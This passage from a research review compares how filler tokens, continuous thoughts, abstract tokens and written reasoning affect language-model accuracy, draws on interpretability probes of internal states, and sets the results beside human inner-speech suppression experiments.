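| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Continuous thoughts, staged training | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |

On GSM8k, written reasoning beat an immediate answer by 26.4 points. Staged training alone added 5.1 points over the immediate answer, and putting pause tokens before the answer added another 2.5. Replacing the pause tokens with continuous thoughts added 10.0 more, so feedback without words produced four times the gain from extra positions. Written reasoning still scored 8.8 points higher than continuous thoughts.

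The last 8.8 points may not be due to words. The written solutions took about 23 tokens before the answer, compared with six continuous thoughts, so they also allowed more feedback. Continuous thoughts can also carry content. When Hao and colleagues converted the first thought of a math problem into tokens, it often corresponded to an intermediate value in the calculation, so it may have carried much the same information as a written number.

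On ProsQA, comparing continuous thoughts only with written reasoning would be misleading, because nearly all of the improvement came from the staged training. The model scored 77.5% with written reasoning and 97.0% with continuous thoughts. After staged training, it scored 95.5% with no thoughts and 96.6% with pause tokens. Hao and colleagues attribute the advantage of continuous thoughts to their ability to keep several possible paths open at once, but also note that computing capacity may not be what limits the model on this task.

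The staged training also means that the model learned from written solutions before it worked without them. When it had to learn continuous thoughts from questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, that also uses written reasoning in training but not in testing. In CODI, a model learns to match the internal states of one that reasons in writing.

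### A vocabulary with no meaning at first

A method from IBM Research still has the model choose tokens, but replaces ordinary words with new tokens that have no prior meaning. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo added 64 of these tokens to existing models. Before answering, a model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them, which the paper calls an abstract chain of thought. Unlike filler, the sequence depends on the question, and the model feeds each token it chooses back into its first layer.

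The model has to be trained to use the new tokens. In the first part of the training, it sees a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and an answer. It can use the written solution when processing the abstract tokens, but only the question and the abstract tokens when predicting the answer, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the abstract tokens. The model then practices producing the abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this warm-up, it is trained with reinforcement learning, in which another model scores its responses and training favors the token sequences that led to good ones.

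The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Stepwise internalization gradually removes the written steps during training without replacing them.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Stepwise internalization | 88.6% | 169 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
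| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, with similar training | 92.6% | 1,671 |

With full training, abstract tokens came within 1.8 points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth of the tokens. The gap was nine problems, which could easily be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 50.5% and 51.5%.

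The difference between the 90.8% for abstract tokens and the 78.6% for pause tokens may not come from feedback, because the models with pause tokens had neither the warm-up nor the reinforcement learning. Stepwise internalization better shows what training can do by itself. It reached 88.6%, only 2.2 points less, without abstract tokens or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 2.8 points for both written reasoning and abstract tokens, so these results leave little that only the abstract tokens can explain. A more direct test would give pause tokens the same warm-up and reinforcement learning, like the test Hao and colleagues ran with their staged training.

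The abstract tokens seem to carry some information. When the researchers shuffled them, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8% in a separate set of runs. If only the number of positions mattered, their order should not have affected accuracy, although a model trained on one kind of sequence might also do worse with an unfamiliar one.

The tests also allow ordinary writing, because the limit of 128 applies only to the abstract tokens and the model can produce any amount of ordinary text after them. On MATH-500 it wrote little. On the harder problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, its output averaged 3,438 tokens, at least 3,300 of them ordinary text. Its AIME score of 24.4%, against 25.6% with written reasoning, therefore doesn't measure reasoning without words.

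## What the model's internal states hold during filler

Accuracy scores show only whether filler helps, so researchers study what the model does at the filler positions by examining its internal states, the lists of numbers it holds at each position after each layer. In DeepSeek V3, the states at the filler dots contain facts and intermediate results that appear nowhere in the text, and these affect the answer. But in Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the filler positions couldn't receive any information about the question.

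### Which positions read from which

In each layer, attention weights determine how much information a position takes from each earlier one. Comparing the weights with and without filler shows whether information could be reaching the answer by a different route.

Brauer and colleagues compared attention in DeepSeek V3 with and without filler, on problems that add a number to a fact. Most of the attention from the position that produces the answer (70–90%) always went to the instructions and solved examples. Without filler, its attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With 100 dots of filler, 3–4% went to the question in that layer and 18% went to the filler. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the attention from the filler positions went to the question, and about a fifth of the attention from later dots went to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay, in which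 information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

Attention weights show where information could travel, but not whether it mattered. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment that redirected 16–24% of the attention in four models without appreciably improving any of them. The claim that filler tokens relay information therefore needs support from measurements of what their internal states contain and what happens when researchers change those states.

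### Reading numbers out of the dots

The logit lens applies the final step of a model, which turns its last state into next-token probabilities, to states from earlier layers (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). It shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer.

Suppose the model must add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). At a dot, it normally predicts another dot. If the lens gives 74 as the most likely number in layer 50, the state at that dot contains tungsten's atomic number in roughly the form the model would use to write it.

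In December 2024, Bharadwaj made an early attempt to decode filler this way in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a small four-layer model trained on Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM task. In the first two layers, the lens mostly showed numbers from the written solution. By the last layer, the filler dot was the top prediction, but the numbers often still ranked second.

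This is weaker evidence of hidden calculation than it seems. Half of the training examples contained written solutions, so the second-ranked number may be what the model would have written if it had mistaken the example for one of those. Bharadwaj also doesn't report a score without filler, so it is unclear whether the model needed the dots.

Brauer and colleagues used large models that had not been trained to use filler. They gave 1,000 two-fact problems, each with ten filler dots, to DeepSeek V3 and examined the 244 it answered correctly. The table shows where each value was easiest to read and how often it was the top-ranked number there.

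| Value | Example | Best position and layer | Top-ranked number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 74 | the label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | 6 | one of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | the answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact appears early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. The first fact is clearest at the label that introduces the dots, a label Brauer and colleagues count as part of the filler. They got nearly the same percentages, at the same positions and layers, with a newer lens, developed at Anthropic, that estimates how changing a state would affect later layers.

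The last row of the table is weak evidence about filler. DeepSeek answered all of these problems correctly, so the sum had to become the top prediction at the answer position by the final layer. Looking for the sum at the filler positions is a better test. When Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from all the filler positions, the sum was among the two strongest numbers in 21.7% of correctly answered problems, but in only 2.0% of the others.

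The two facts were still present in DeepSeek's internal states when it got the answer wrong. They were the two strongest numbers more often in wrong answers (55%) than in correct ones (34%), partly because no sum was competing with them. DeepSeek seems to have recalled 74 and 6 and then failed to add them, which supports the earlier suggestion that writing "74 + 6" would help it far more than dots do. When DeepSeek got questions about capital cities wrong, however, the name of the city was also harder to find, so recall sometimes failed too.

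When a filler state contains 74, the model could have recalled it as a fact rather than calculated it. The systems of equations are more informative because the model has to calculate every value after the first. The table uses the earlier example with bec and cad. It shows how often each value was among the two strongest numbers in the filler, over 1,824 correctly answered cases with dots or counting as filler.

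| Step | Value in the example | Among the two strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the question | 50 | 2% |
| Doubled | 100 | 11% |
| Value of cad | 79 | 82% |
| Doubled again | 158 | 61% |
| Answer | 129 | 22% |

The strongest number in the filler states was usually 79, which DeepSeek had to calculate. If the states had only copied the question, the 50 in it should have been easy to find. Brauer and colleagues may have missed a clearer 50 in the early layers, since they used only the later half, where the lens is more reliable, but that would not explain why 79 appeared.

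### Moving the states to another problem

A number can be present in a state without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by moving the states from one problem into another.

The method relies on how a model stores its intermediate results. In each layer, every position produces a key, which determines how much attention later positions give it, and a value, which is the information passed to them. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, the model keeps these in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Information from the dots reaches the answer position only through their keys and values, so replacing only those entries changes what the filler contributes without changing the question.

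One question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128), and another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107). The researcher runs both, then replaces the cached entries for the dots in the silicon problem with those from the Mozart problem. The silicon question is still in the model's input, so the model should answer as before if the dots do nothing. If the dots' entries hold Mozart's age at death, 128 should become more likely.

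Brauer and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of problems and 100 dots. Among the model's possible next tokens, ranked by probability, the answer to the other problem rose from about 96th place to 11th. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of cases where it had solved the other problem correctly and its own incorrectly.

If replacing the states only disturbed the model in a general way, it should not favor one particular number. A more specific test on two-fact problems makes that explanation even less likely. With 50 dots, the first fact was often readable through the lens at 12 filler positions. Brauer and colleagues paired problems that differed only in the first fact and moved the states at just those 12 positions from one problem to the other. This raised the other problem's answer by 65 places, almost as much as moving the states at all 53 filler positions (70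 places). Moving the states at the remaining 41 raised it by only 12 places. The positions where the lens finds the fact are therefore the ones that affect the answer most.

For the systems of equations, replacing all the filler states with those from another problem raised that problem's answer from 236th place to 15th, but the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. It changed its answer in 34.7% of cases, usually to some other number, and kept its original answer in the remaining 65%. It may have kept the original because the answer position still attends a little to the question directly. The transplants show that the states at the dots influence the answer, but not how much of the gain in accuracy depends on them.

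### One pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues also used the lens to compare filler with written reasoning. DeepSeek solved 500 systems of equations in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and written steps.

When the model answered immediately, the values appeared in order from earlier to later layers, all at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the token where the model wrote it. The filler condition looked like an ordinary single pass with more token positions, which fits the limit on depth described earlier.

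The comparison covers one task and one model and relies on how averaged charts look. Brauer and colleagues say it does not establish that the model uses a different method in each case. Averaging over 500 problems could also hide differences in how the model used the dots from one problem to another. And the charts don't show why spreading out the same steps should nearly double DeepSeek's accuracy.

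### A gain without reading the question

Baherwani and colleagues tested more directly whether filler needs information from the question. They used attention masking, which blocks chosen positions from receiving information from other chosen positions. In the strictest version, the filler received no information from any earlier text, including the question, while the answer position could still receive it from both the question and the filler. The table shows the percentage of four-digit multiplications that Qwen3-235B got right.

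| Filler and prompt | Immediate | Filler | Filler cut off from all earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no solved examples | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| Counting, no solved examples, separate runs | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Random numbers, ten solved examples | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |

Cutting the filler off from the question did not remove the gain. The gain that remains can't come from work on the particular problem at the filler positions, because the model computes its states there from the filler alone, which is the same every time. The states after "1 2 3 4 5" are the same for 4,721 × 3,865 as for any other problem of the same length, so they can't contain part of the product. The model must do any multiplication elsewhere, at the end of the question or after the filler.

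Each score comes from 1,000 problems, so any one of these gains could be partly chance, though all three comparisons went in the same direction. The paper does not explain why the immediate score was 57.3% in one set of runs and 41.8% in another. The log-probability the model gave to the correct answer, a more sensitive measure, supports the result in the first row. It rose by 0.63 with ordinary filler and 0.64 with filler cut off from the question.

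Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the shifted positions or redistributed attention mentioned earlier. Irrelevant text can help even when it comes before the question, where the model's processing of that text cannot use the question. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that inserting 55 repetitions of "he" before a question improved performance. It attributes the gain to changes in the part of each layer that transforms every position separately. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the same researchers reproduced such gains by changing the model's internal values directly.

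This explanation probably does not cover every model. Filler that can't attend to the question is much like filler placed before it, which barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 with multiplication and did nothing for DeepSeek V3. These models' gains from filler therefore seem to depend mostly on the filler attending to the question. Brauer and colleagues did not run the masking test on DeepSeek's systems of equations. Doing so would show how much of the 30-point gain remains when the dots can't attend to the problem.

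### Comparing two fillers from the inside

Baherwani and colleagues also examined why a list of animals helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code more than Fibonacci numbers did. They used activation patching: they ran the model with Fibonacci filler and, one layer at a time, replaced its states at the filler positions with states from a run with the animal list. This resembles the cache transplants, except that the states come from a different filler instead of a different problem.

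Patching in layer 0 recovered 95% of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers, and patching in layer 30 recovered all of it. Recovery fell to 54% by layer 50 and to zero by layer 70. The layer 0 result is almost guaranteed, because states in the first layer contain little beyond the tokens themselves, so patching them is nearly the same as using the animal list. The later decline is more informative because it suggests that the useful information from the filler has reached the answer position before layer 70. Patching a single position did not help, so the effect depends on many positions together.

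None of this shows that the states contain anything about the code. The animal list might put the model in a state that helps it count, whatever the problem. Baherwani and colleagues similarly say that early states may steer later computation without containing its results.

The researchers tested separately for task content using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal states, in this case the correct number of variables. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with the animal list, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The animal list is the same for every problem, so the model's states while processing it could predict the count better than chance only if they contained information about the code.

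The probe could do fairly well without detecting the count itself, by picking up the length of the code, since longer pieces probably contain more variables. Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use what the probe finds. The test set was probably small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/150. The score without filler varied between 41% and 57% from layer 30 to layer 75. The advantage of the animal list is more convincing because it appears in every reported layer after the first.

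### Content in the text and content in the states

When filler replaces written reasoning, the model's internal states can still hold the missing content. For example, when a model is solving a system of equations, its states at a row of dots can contain 79, a number it needs next. If the model writes 79 in the text instead, a reader can see it and the model can take it in again at the first layer.

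If DeepSeek calculates 79 at the dots and then uses it, its filler gain involves unwritten content, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of extra processing alone. The remaining gap between filler and written reasoning then shows the advantage of putting results into words over keeping them in internal states. Part of that advantage is that written results can pass through all the layers again. In Qwen3-235B's multiplication, however, filler helped without containing anything about the problem, and an accuracy score can't distinguish this case from DeepSeek's.

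Someone who inspects the states may be able to read their content without knowing the answer in advance. Brauer and colleagues combined the lens readings for each problem into a list of the 50 strongest tokens. One list for a two-fact problem included the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "Np", 5 and 93, which suggests boron (element 5) plus neptunium (element 93). They showed the lists, without the questions, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it which two numbers the original model had been thinking about.

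For DeepSeek V3, Sonnet identified both numbers in 82.3% of correctly answered problems. This figure overstates how clearly the numbers appear. The two strongest numbers in the list were the right ones in only 35.2% of problems, and Sonnet did about as well (36.4%) when it was given only the numbers. It relied heavily on the names of elements, which could be in the states simply because they were in the question. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still recovered both in 39.2% of problems. The 82% for the value of cad in the systems of equations is better evidence, because those questions contain no helpful names and using Sonnet made no difference.

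All of these problems have intermediate results that fit into a token or a short name. The lens can miss content that does not correspond to any word, such as a spread of possibilities, and it does not show work done in the attention patterns. So the state at a dot may still contain something about the problem even if the lens finds nothing there.

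## Changing the words while keeping their number

Researchers can also change what a person says or a model writes while keeping the amount the same. If the content matters, a useful word should help more than an irrelevant one that takes just as long to say. In most of these experiments, it does. The main exception is a set of small models trained on reasoning from other problems, which solved mazes about as well as, or better than, models trained on correct reasoning.

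### Naming the next task

Emerson and Miyake concluded that people switching between tasks cue themselves with the name of the next task. A direct test is to have people say that name aloud and compare them with people who say something irrelevant. Both groups keep their speech system busy, but only the first group is reminded which task comes next.

*Age differences in executive functioning across the lifespan* (Kray, Eber and Lindenberger, 2004) describes such an experiment by Goschke (2000). A cue showed which task came next, and participants then said either the name of that task or an irrelevant name. Saying the task's name substantially reduced the switch cost, but only when the interval between the cue and the item to be judged was long. With a short interval, people may not have had time to use the word.

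Kray, Eber and Karbach (2008), in *Verbal self-instructions in task switching*, measured how much worse people did when a block mixed two tasks than when it contained only one. Naming the next task substantially reduced this difference compared with saying nothing, while saying unrelated words increased it. The increase matches the usual effect of suppression, but the reduction is more informative because distraction can't explain an improvement.

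However, naming a task aloud differs from inner speech. People hear what they say, and the instruction makes them prepare for the next task when they otherwise might not. The result shows that a relevant word can help, but not that people silently say such words without being told to.

In a 2004 experiment by Kray and colleagues, 16 children, 16 younger adults and 16 older adults judged whether a picture showed an animal or a fruit, or whether it was gray or colored. After a cue such as "COLOR", they read a word aloud, pressed a key or did nothing until the picture appeared. The word could be compatible with the task ("gray"), irrelevant ("sand") or compatible only with the other task ("fruit"). The original German words all had one syllable and four letters, so the amount of speech was nearly constant. The table shows average response times in milliseconds when the two tasks were mixed.

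| Before the picture | Children | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,041 | 507 | 871 |
| Key press | 1,226 | 561 | 1,030 |
| Compatible word | 1,120 | 532 | 833 |
| Irrelevant word | 1,153 | 557 | 810 |
| Word for the other task | 1,147 | 562 | 839 |

Younger adults responded 25 milliseconds faster after a compatible word than after an irrelevant one, and children 33 milliseconds faster, but older adults responded 23 milliseconds slower. Words for the other task mainly increased errors. Older adults made errors on 12.4% of trials after such words and 5.5% after irrelevant ones, and children on 13.5% and 8.8%. Younger adults made errors on about 5% of trials in both cases.

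The content of the words mattered, but the compatible words may not have worked as reminders. Kray and colleagues analyzed only trials in which the compatible word also matched the correct response, so "gray" came before a gray picture and revealed the correct answer. The words for the other task always matched the wrong key. A reminder should help most when people have to switch between tasks, but the compatible word helped younger adults about as much when they did only one task (23 milliseconds), and it helped children more (75 milliseconds). This fits better with people preparing the answer than remembering the task.

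Older adults responded 61 milliseconds faster after reading an irrelevant word aloud than after doing nothing, with almost the same error rate. This resembles a language model's gain from filler tokens, since the word had no useful content. Reading aloud may have kept them alert, though pressing a key did not have the same benefit.

Piccardi and colleagues (2020) found no difference between nonsense syllables and spatial words as verbal interference. If that holds generally, the meaning of a repeated word matters little unless it bears on the choice the person is about to make. But the study could have missed a small difference.

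### Longer and shorter solutions with the same plan

A language model's solutions to the same problem can vary greatly in length, but simply comparing the accuracy of long and short solutions is misleading. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports that two small reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, wrote over 5,000 more tokens on average when they got a problem wrong than when they got the same problem right.

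The extra text probably didn't cause the errors. In *Re²* (2026), researchers cut off incorrect solutions partway and had models continue from there. For most of these solutions, starting from the first 20% lowered accuracy significantly, and longer openings lowered it more. A model that makes a mistake early seems to keep writing without recovering, so the extra length is partly a result of the mistake.

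Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, avoided this problem by comparing only solutions that follow the same plan. They had 25 models solve each problem many times, then paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long. Another language model read both with the numbers hidden and judged whether they took the same approach. The models wrote all the solutions themselves, so the text was like what they normally produce.

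The table shows how much more accurate the longer solutions were on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The researchers repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether the result depended on the first judge, a Qwen model.

| Models | Qwen as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
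| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, using at least 50% more tokens made almost no difference. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained a little, but models that others trained from the same starting point with the same recipe did not. The two judges' results are close for both groups. They differ more for models without reasoning training, where the pairs Opus chose make longer solutions look slightly harmful. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, some of these models did benefit from longer solutions, with Mistral-7B gaining 7.9 points.

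Wang and Reid had language models label what the additional text did, without telling them which solutions were correct. Restating or elaborating on a step was no more common when the longer solution was the only correct one than when it was the only wrong one. Checking was more common when the longer solution was the correct one, both in the DeepSeek models and in the other reasoning models. A person who adds 36, 47 and 28 can check the total by subtracting 28 to see whether 83 is left. This takes more words, as restating a step would, but it also adds a new calculation.

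The comparison does not rule out the second explanation, that words help by allowing more processing. Even the shorter solution is a complete chain of thought, often a long one. A model could need many of the passes those tokens provide and still gain nothing from a few hundred more. The result shows that extra length is of little use once the reasoning is complete, but not that the first tokens help only through their content.

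### Masked numbers and padded solutions

Wang and Reid also rewrote solutions to make them shorter or longer while keeping the same steps. In one example, someone has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The short version contains little more than "6 + 8 = 14" and "14 − 5 = 9". The long version describes each purchase and gift in a full sentence. They masked the numbers in the solution, gave it to a model with the original question, and had the model complete "The answer is".

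When a language model had checked that the versions were equivalent, the longer ones typically improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many of the individual gains could be due to chance. Some effects were large and inconsistent. When models had to work out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, longer prose lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 20.6 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 16.4.

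In another test with stricter masking, the advantage of longer prose roughly tripled in the median case. For Qwen3-4B on a set of simple word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. With the numbers gone, the short version of the toy problem is mostly placeholders and operators, while the long version still includes the information that toys were bought and given away. The larger advantage suggests that models use the relationships described in the prose as well as the intermediate numbers. But it is weak evidence of how useful longer prose normally is, because masking destroys most of the short version. Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test.

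The longer version also has more tokens, so masking alone doesn't rule out an effect of length. To test for that effect, they padded short solutions with fluent text that contributed nothing to the reasoning. This was a separate experiment in which the numbers stayed visible, although the paper's abstract reads as if it was part of the masking test. It used GSM8K solutions of about 19, 139 and 285 words, each cut off before the final step. The padded version added irrelevant text to the 19-word solution to bring it to about 119 words, so the 139-word solution is the closest match in length.

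| Model | Padded minus short solution | Longer solution minus padded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit of longer prose. That is roughly right for five of the six models, but Mistral-7B gained 4.9 points from padding, about a sixth of the 29.6 points it gained from the longer solution.

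In this test the model already has most of the solution, whereas in the experiments that place filler before an immediate answer it has only the question. The 19-word version alone raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering immediately, and only the last step remained. Extra positions could add little at that point, so the failure of padding doesn't conflict with the filler gains in recent models. It does show that longer solutions beat shorter ones mainly because of the content of the added words.

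The reverse test, which keeps the steps of a solution but cuts the number of words, leads to a similar conclusion. Wang and Reid shortened models' own solutions from about 300 words to 27 and detected no loss of accuracy on 300 problems, though a test of that size could miss a loss of a few percentage points.

Neither test replaces the whole solution with irrelevant prose of the same length. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing an immediate answer with four kinds of reasoning: the model's own, a correct solution supplied by the researcher, the same solution with a small error, and an irrelevant text of equal length. The irrelevant text would be the closest equivalent to having a person say "sand" instead of "gray".

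### Errors in examples and errors in the solution

An influential early result seemed to show that correct content hardly matters. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 prompts with worked examples that each contained one error. One example adds 10 books and 38 books but writes the equation as "10 + 8 = 48". They report that such errors had little effect on arithmetic, whereas adding steps to hand-written examples raised the GSM8K score from 64.7% to 70.1%. They concluded that the length of a chain of thought matters more than its accuracy.

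However, the errors were in examples about other problems. GPT-3.5 still wrote its own solution to the question it had to answer, and it did not have to repeat the mistake. An example with a wrong number can still show how to lay out a solution, and in the books example the next line gives the correct sum. In coin-flip problems, where a mistake changes every later state, Jin and colleagues found that one error often disrupted the whole chain.

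The longer examples did not isolate the effect of length either, because the added steps had the model restate the question, write an equation or check its answer. Checking distinguished the more successful long solutions in Wang and Reid's experiment, so it may also explain some of the gain here.

A wrong step lowers accuracy much more when it is in the solution to the problem itself. When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points in every model they tested. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, models given a corrupted solution did 9 to 34 points worse than when they answered immediately. The corrupted solution gave the models more tokens than an immediate answer did, so extra processing cannot explain this result, and the models were evidently using the content of the text.

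### Training on the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) changed the content during training. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, a model writes out a search in a fixed notation, listing the squares it considers and how far each is from the start and the goal. The notation follows a standard search algorithm called A*, so a program can check every step.

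Some models learned from correct searches. Others learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with the search from another maze, so the search might go through walls. The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path. The last column is for mazes made by a random digging process, a type that neither training set included.

| Training mazes | Training text before the path | Same kind of maze | Randomly dug mazes |
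|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct search | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Search from another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops allowed | Correct search | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops allowed | Search from another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on the wrong searches did as well as those trained on correct ones, or much better, though none of the searches they wrote was valid for the maze they were given. Further training that rewarded correct paths widened their lead on mazes without loops, to 99.5% against 89.6%. In models trained on correct searches of mazes that could have loops, this kind of training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the search before it was valid.

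These results show that a model can benefit from training with text whose content is wrong for every problem, but not that a model trained on meaningful reasoning ignores its meaning. The shuffled searches never helped predict the path, so the model trained on them had to learn to find it from the maze itself. In sensible solutions, intermediate results help predict what follows, so a model can learn to use them. Wang and Reid's corrupted solutions show that models trained on sensible solutions do.

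An experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this distinction. When they shuffled a small share of the searches in the training data, accuracy fell. As they shuffled more, it eventually rose again and matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct searches. They take this to mean that the consistency of the text matters more than its correctness. The result could also arise if a model trained mostly on correct searches learns to rely on them and so loses accuracy because of the wrong ones, while a model trained only on wrong searches learns to ignore them.

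It is less clear why the shuffled searches helped at all. They may work like filler, giving the model thousands of positions at which to process the maze. Or they may have helped during training, because even a search from another maze shows how squares connect and how a search proceeds. Comparing these models with one trained only on paths can't separate the two explanations, because that model had neither the extra positions nor the searches to learn from. Training a model with a row of dots as long as the searches could separate them. If it did as well as the models trained on shuffled searches, the extra positions would be enough to explain the benefit. If it did no better than the model trained only on paths, what models learn from the shuffled searches would be the more likely explanation, although the model might simply have failed to learn to use the dots, as models often do.

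## Whether the two designs isolate content equally well

Neither design isolates the content of words. Replacing all of a language model's written reasoning with filler tokens also removes the feedback that lets one step build on another. Articulatory suppression lets a person keep thinking step by step, but it probably doesn't block all inner speech. The same loss of accuracy can therefore have different causes in a person and in a model.

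No published study appears to have used the same task to test people with inner speech suppressed and models with filler tokens, so any claim that the two sets of conditions correspond is an inference.

### Which conditions correspond

| What the condition does | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the words but leaves time or token positions | Repeating "the" | Filler tokens |
| Leaves the words available, for comparison | Tapping a foot | Written reasoning |
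| Leaves the words available and adds nothing | Working undisturbed | No counterpart |
| Removes both the words and the extra processing | No counterpart | Immediate answer |

Repeating "the" corresponds to filler, and tapping corresponds to written reasoning, because of the part each plays in the subtraction.

Tapping is only loosely comparable to written reasoning. Tapping controls for the distraction of a second task. A model that writes out its reasoning has no second task, so in that respect it is more like a person working undisturbed. If a row of dots confuses the model, that confusion adds to the performance gap between dots and written reasoning, and looks like a benefit of words.

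A closer counterpart to tapping would be a model that receives the same dots and then writes out its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 48% of a set of sums after dots alone, 90% after written reasoning alone, and 84% after dots followed by written reasoning. The gap between dots alone and written reasoning alone is 42 points, but 6 of those points come from the disturbance caused by the dots. Jang and colleagues combined filler with written solutions, but not as a control of this kind.

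The immediate-answer condition in the language model tests has no counterpart in the human studies, because psychologists give people time to think in every condition. Someone who gets 60% of the sums right while repeating "the" might have scored 10% or 55% if they had to answer at once. Human studies therefore rarely measure how much time to think helps people who can't use inner speech. Furst and Hitch's students took five to seven seconds per sum with or without suppression, which shows that they used the time but not how much it helped them.

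In Rao and Baddeley's work on Raven's matrices, repeating a word mainly slowed people down, so they may have made up for the loss of inner speech by taking longer. Setting a deadline would show whether they needed the extra time. Studies of mental arithmetic don't seem to have combined suppression with short and long deadlines.

### A competing activity and an unfamiliar input

A person who repeats "the" has to do two things at once, while a model that reads a row of dots has only one task because it doesn't have to respond to the dots. But the dots may be unlike anything the model normally sees before an answer, and some fillers make a model abandon the expected format.

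In people, the competing activity may disturb much more than language. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* gives the example of drivers on the phone. Their driving can be as badly impaired as that of drunk drivers, even with a hands-free phone, but this isn't taken as evidence that people use language to steer.

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, came closest to running one design on both people and models. They were mainly interested in implausible sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". Readers with little attention to spare tend to give such sentences a sensible meaning, here that the bartender blended the cocktail.

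The researchers scattered the parts of addition problems among the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition, participants solved the additions and answered a question about the sentence. In another, they saw the same text but ignored the additions, which let the researchers measure how much the clutter alone lowered accuracy. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

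| Sentence | No additions | Additions to ignore | Additions to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

On implausible sentences, accuracy fell by 17 points in total, and the clutter alone accounted for 8 of them. Without the middle condition, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the second task. The figures are rough because only 14 of the 33 people recruited passed the screening, and Emura and Sugawara ran no statistical tests on the results.

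GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to misread implausible sentences more often when they had to solve the additions, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. The clutter generally lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, and having to solve the additions made no significant further difference. The apparent effect of a competing task on these four models therefore came mostly from the strange text.

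Even in the first group, the extra errors may not mean that the two tasks competed for anything. The models solved the additions before answering the question, so they may have had more text between the sentence and their answer. The second task was also arithmetic, so the errors are not evidence about blocking inner speech in particular.

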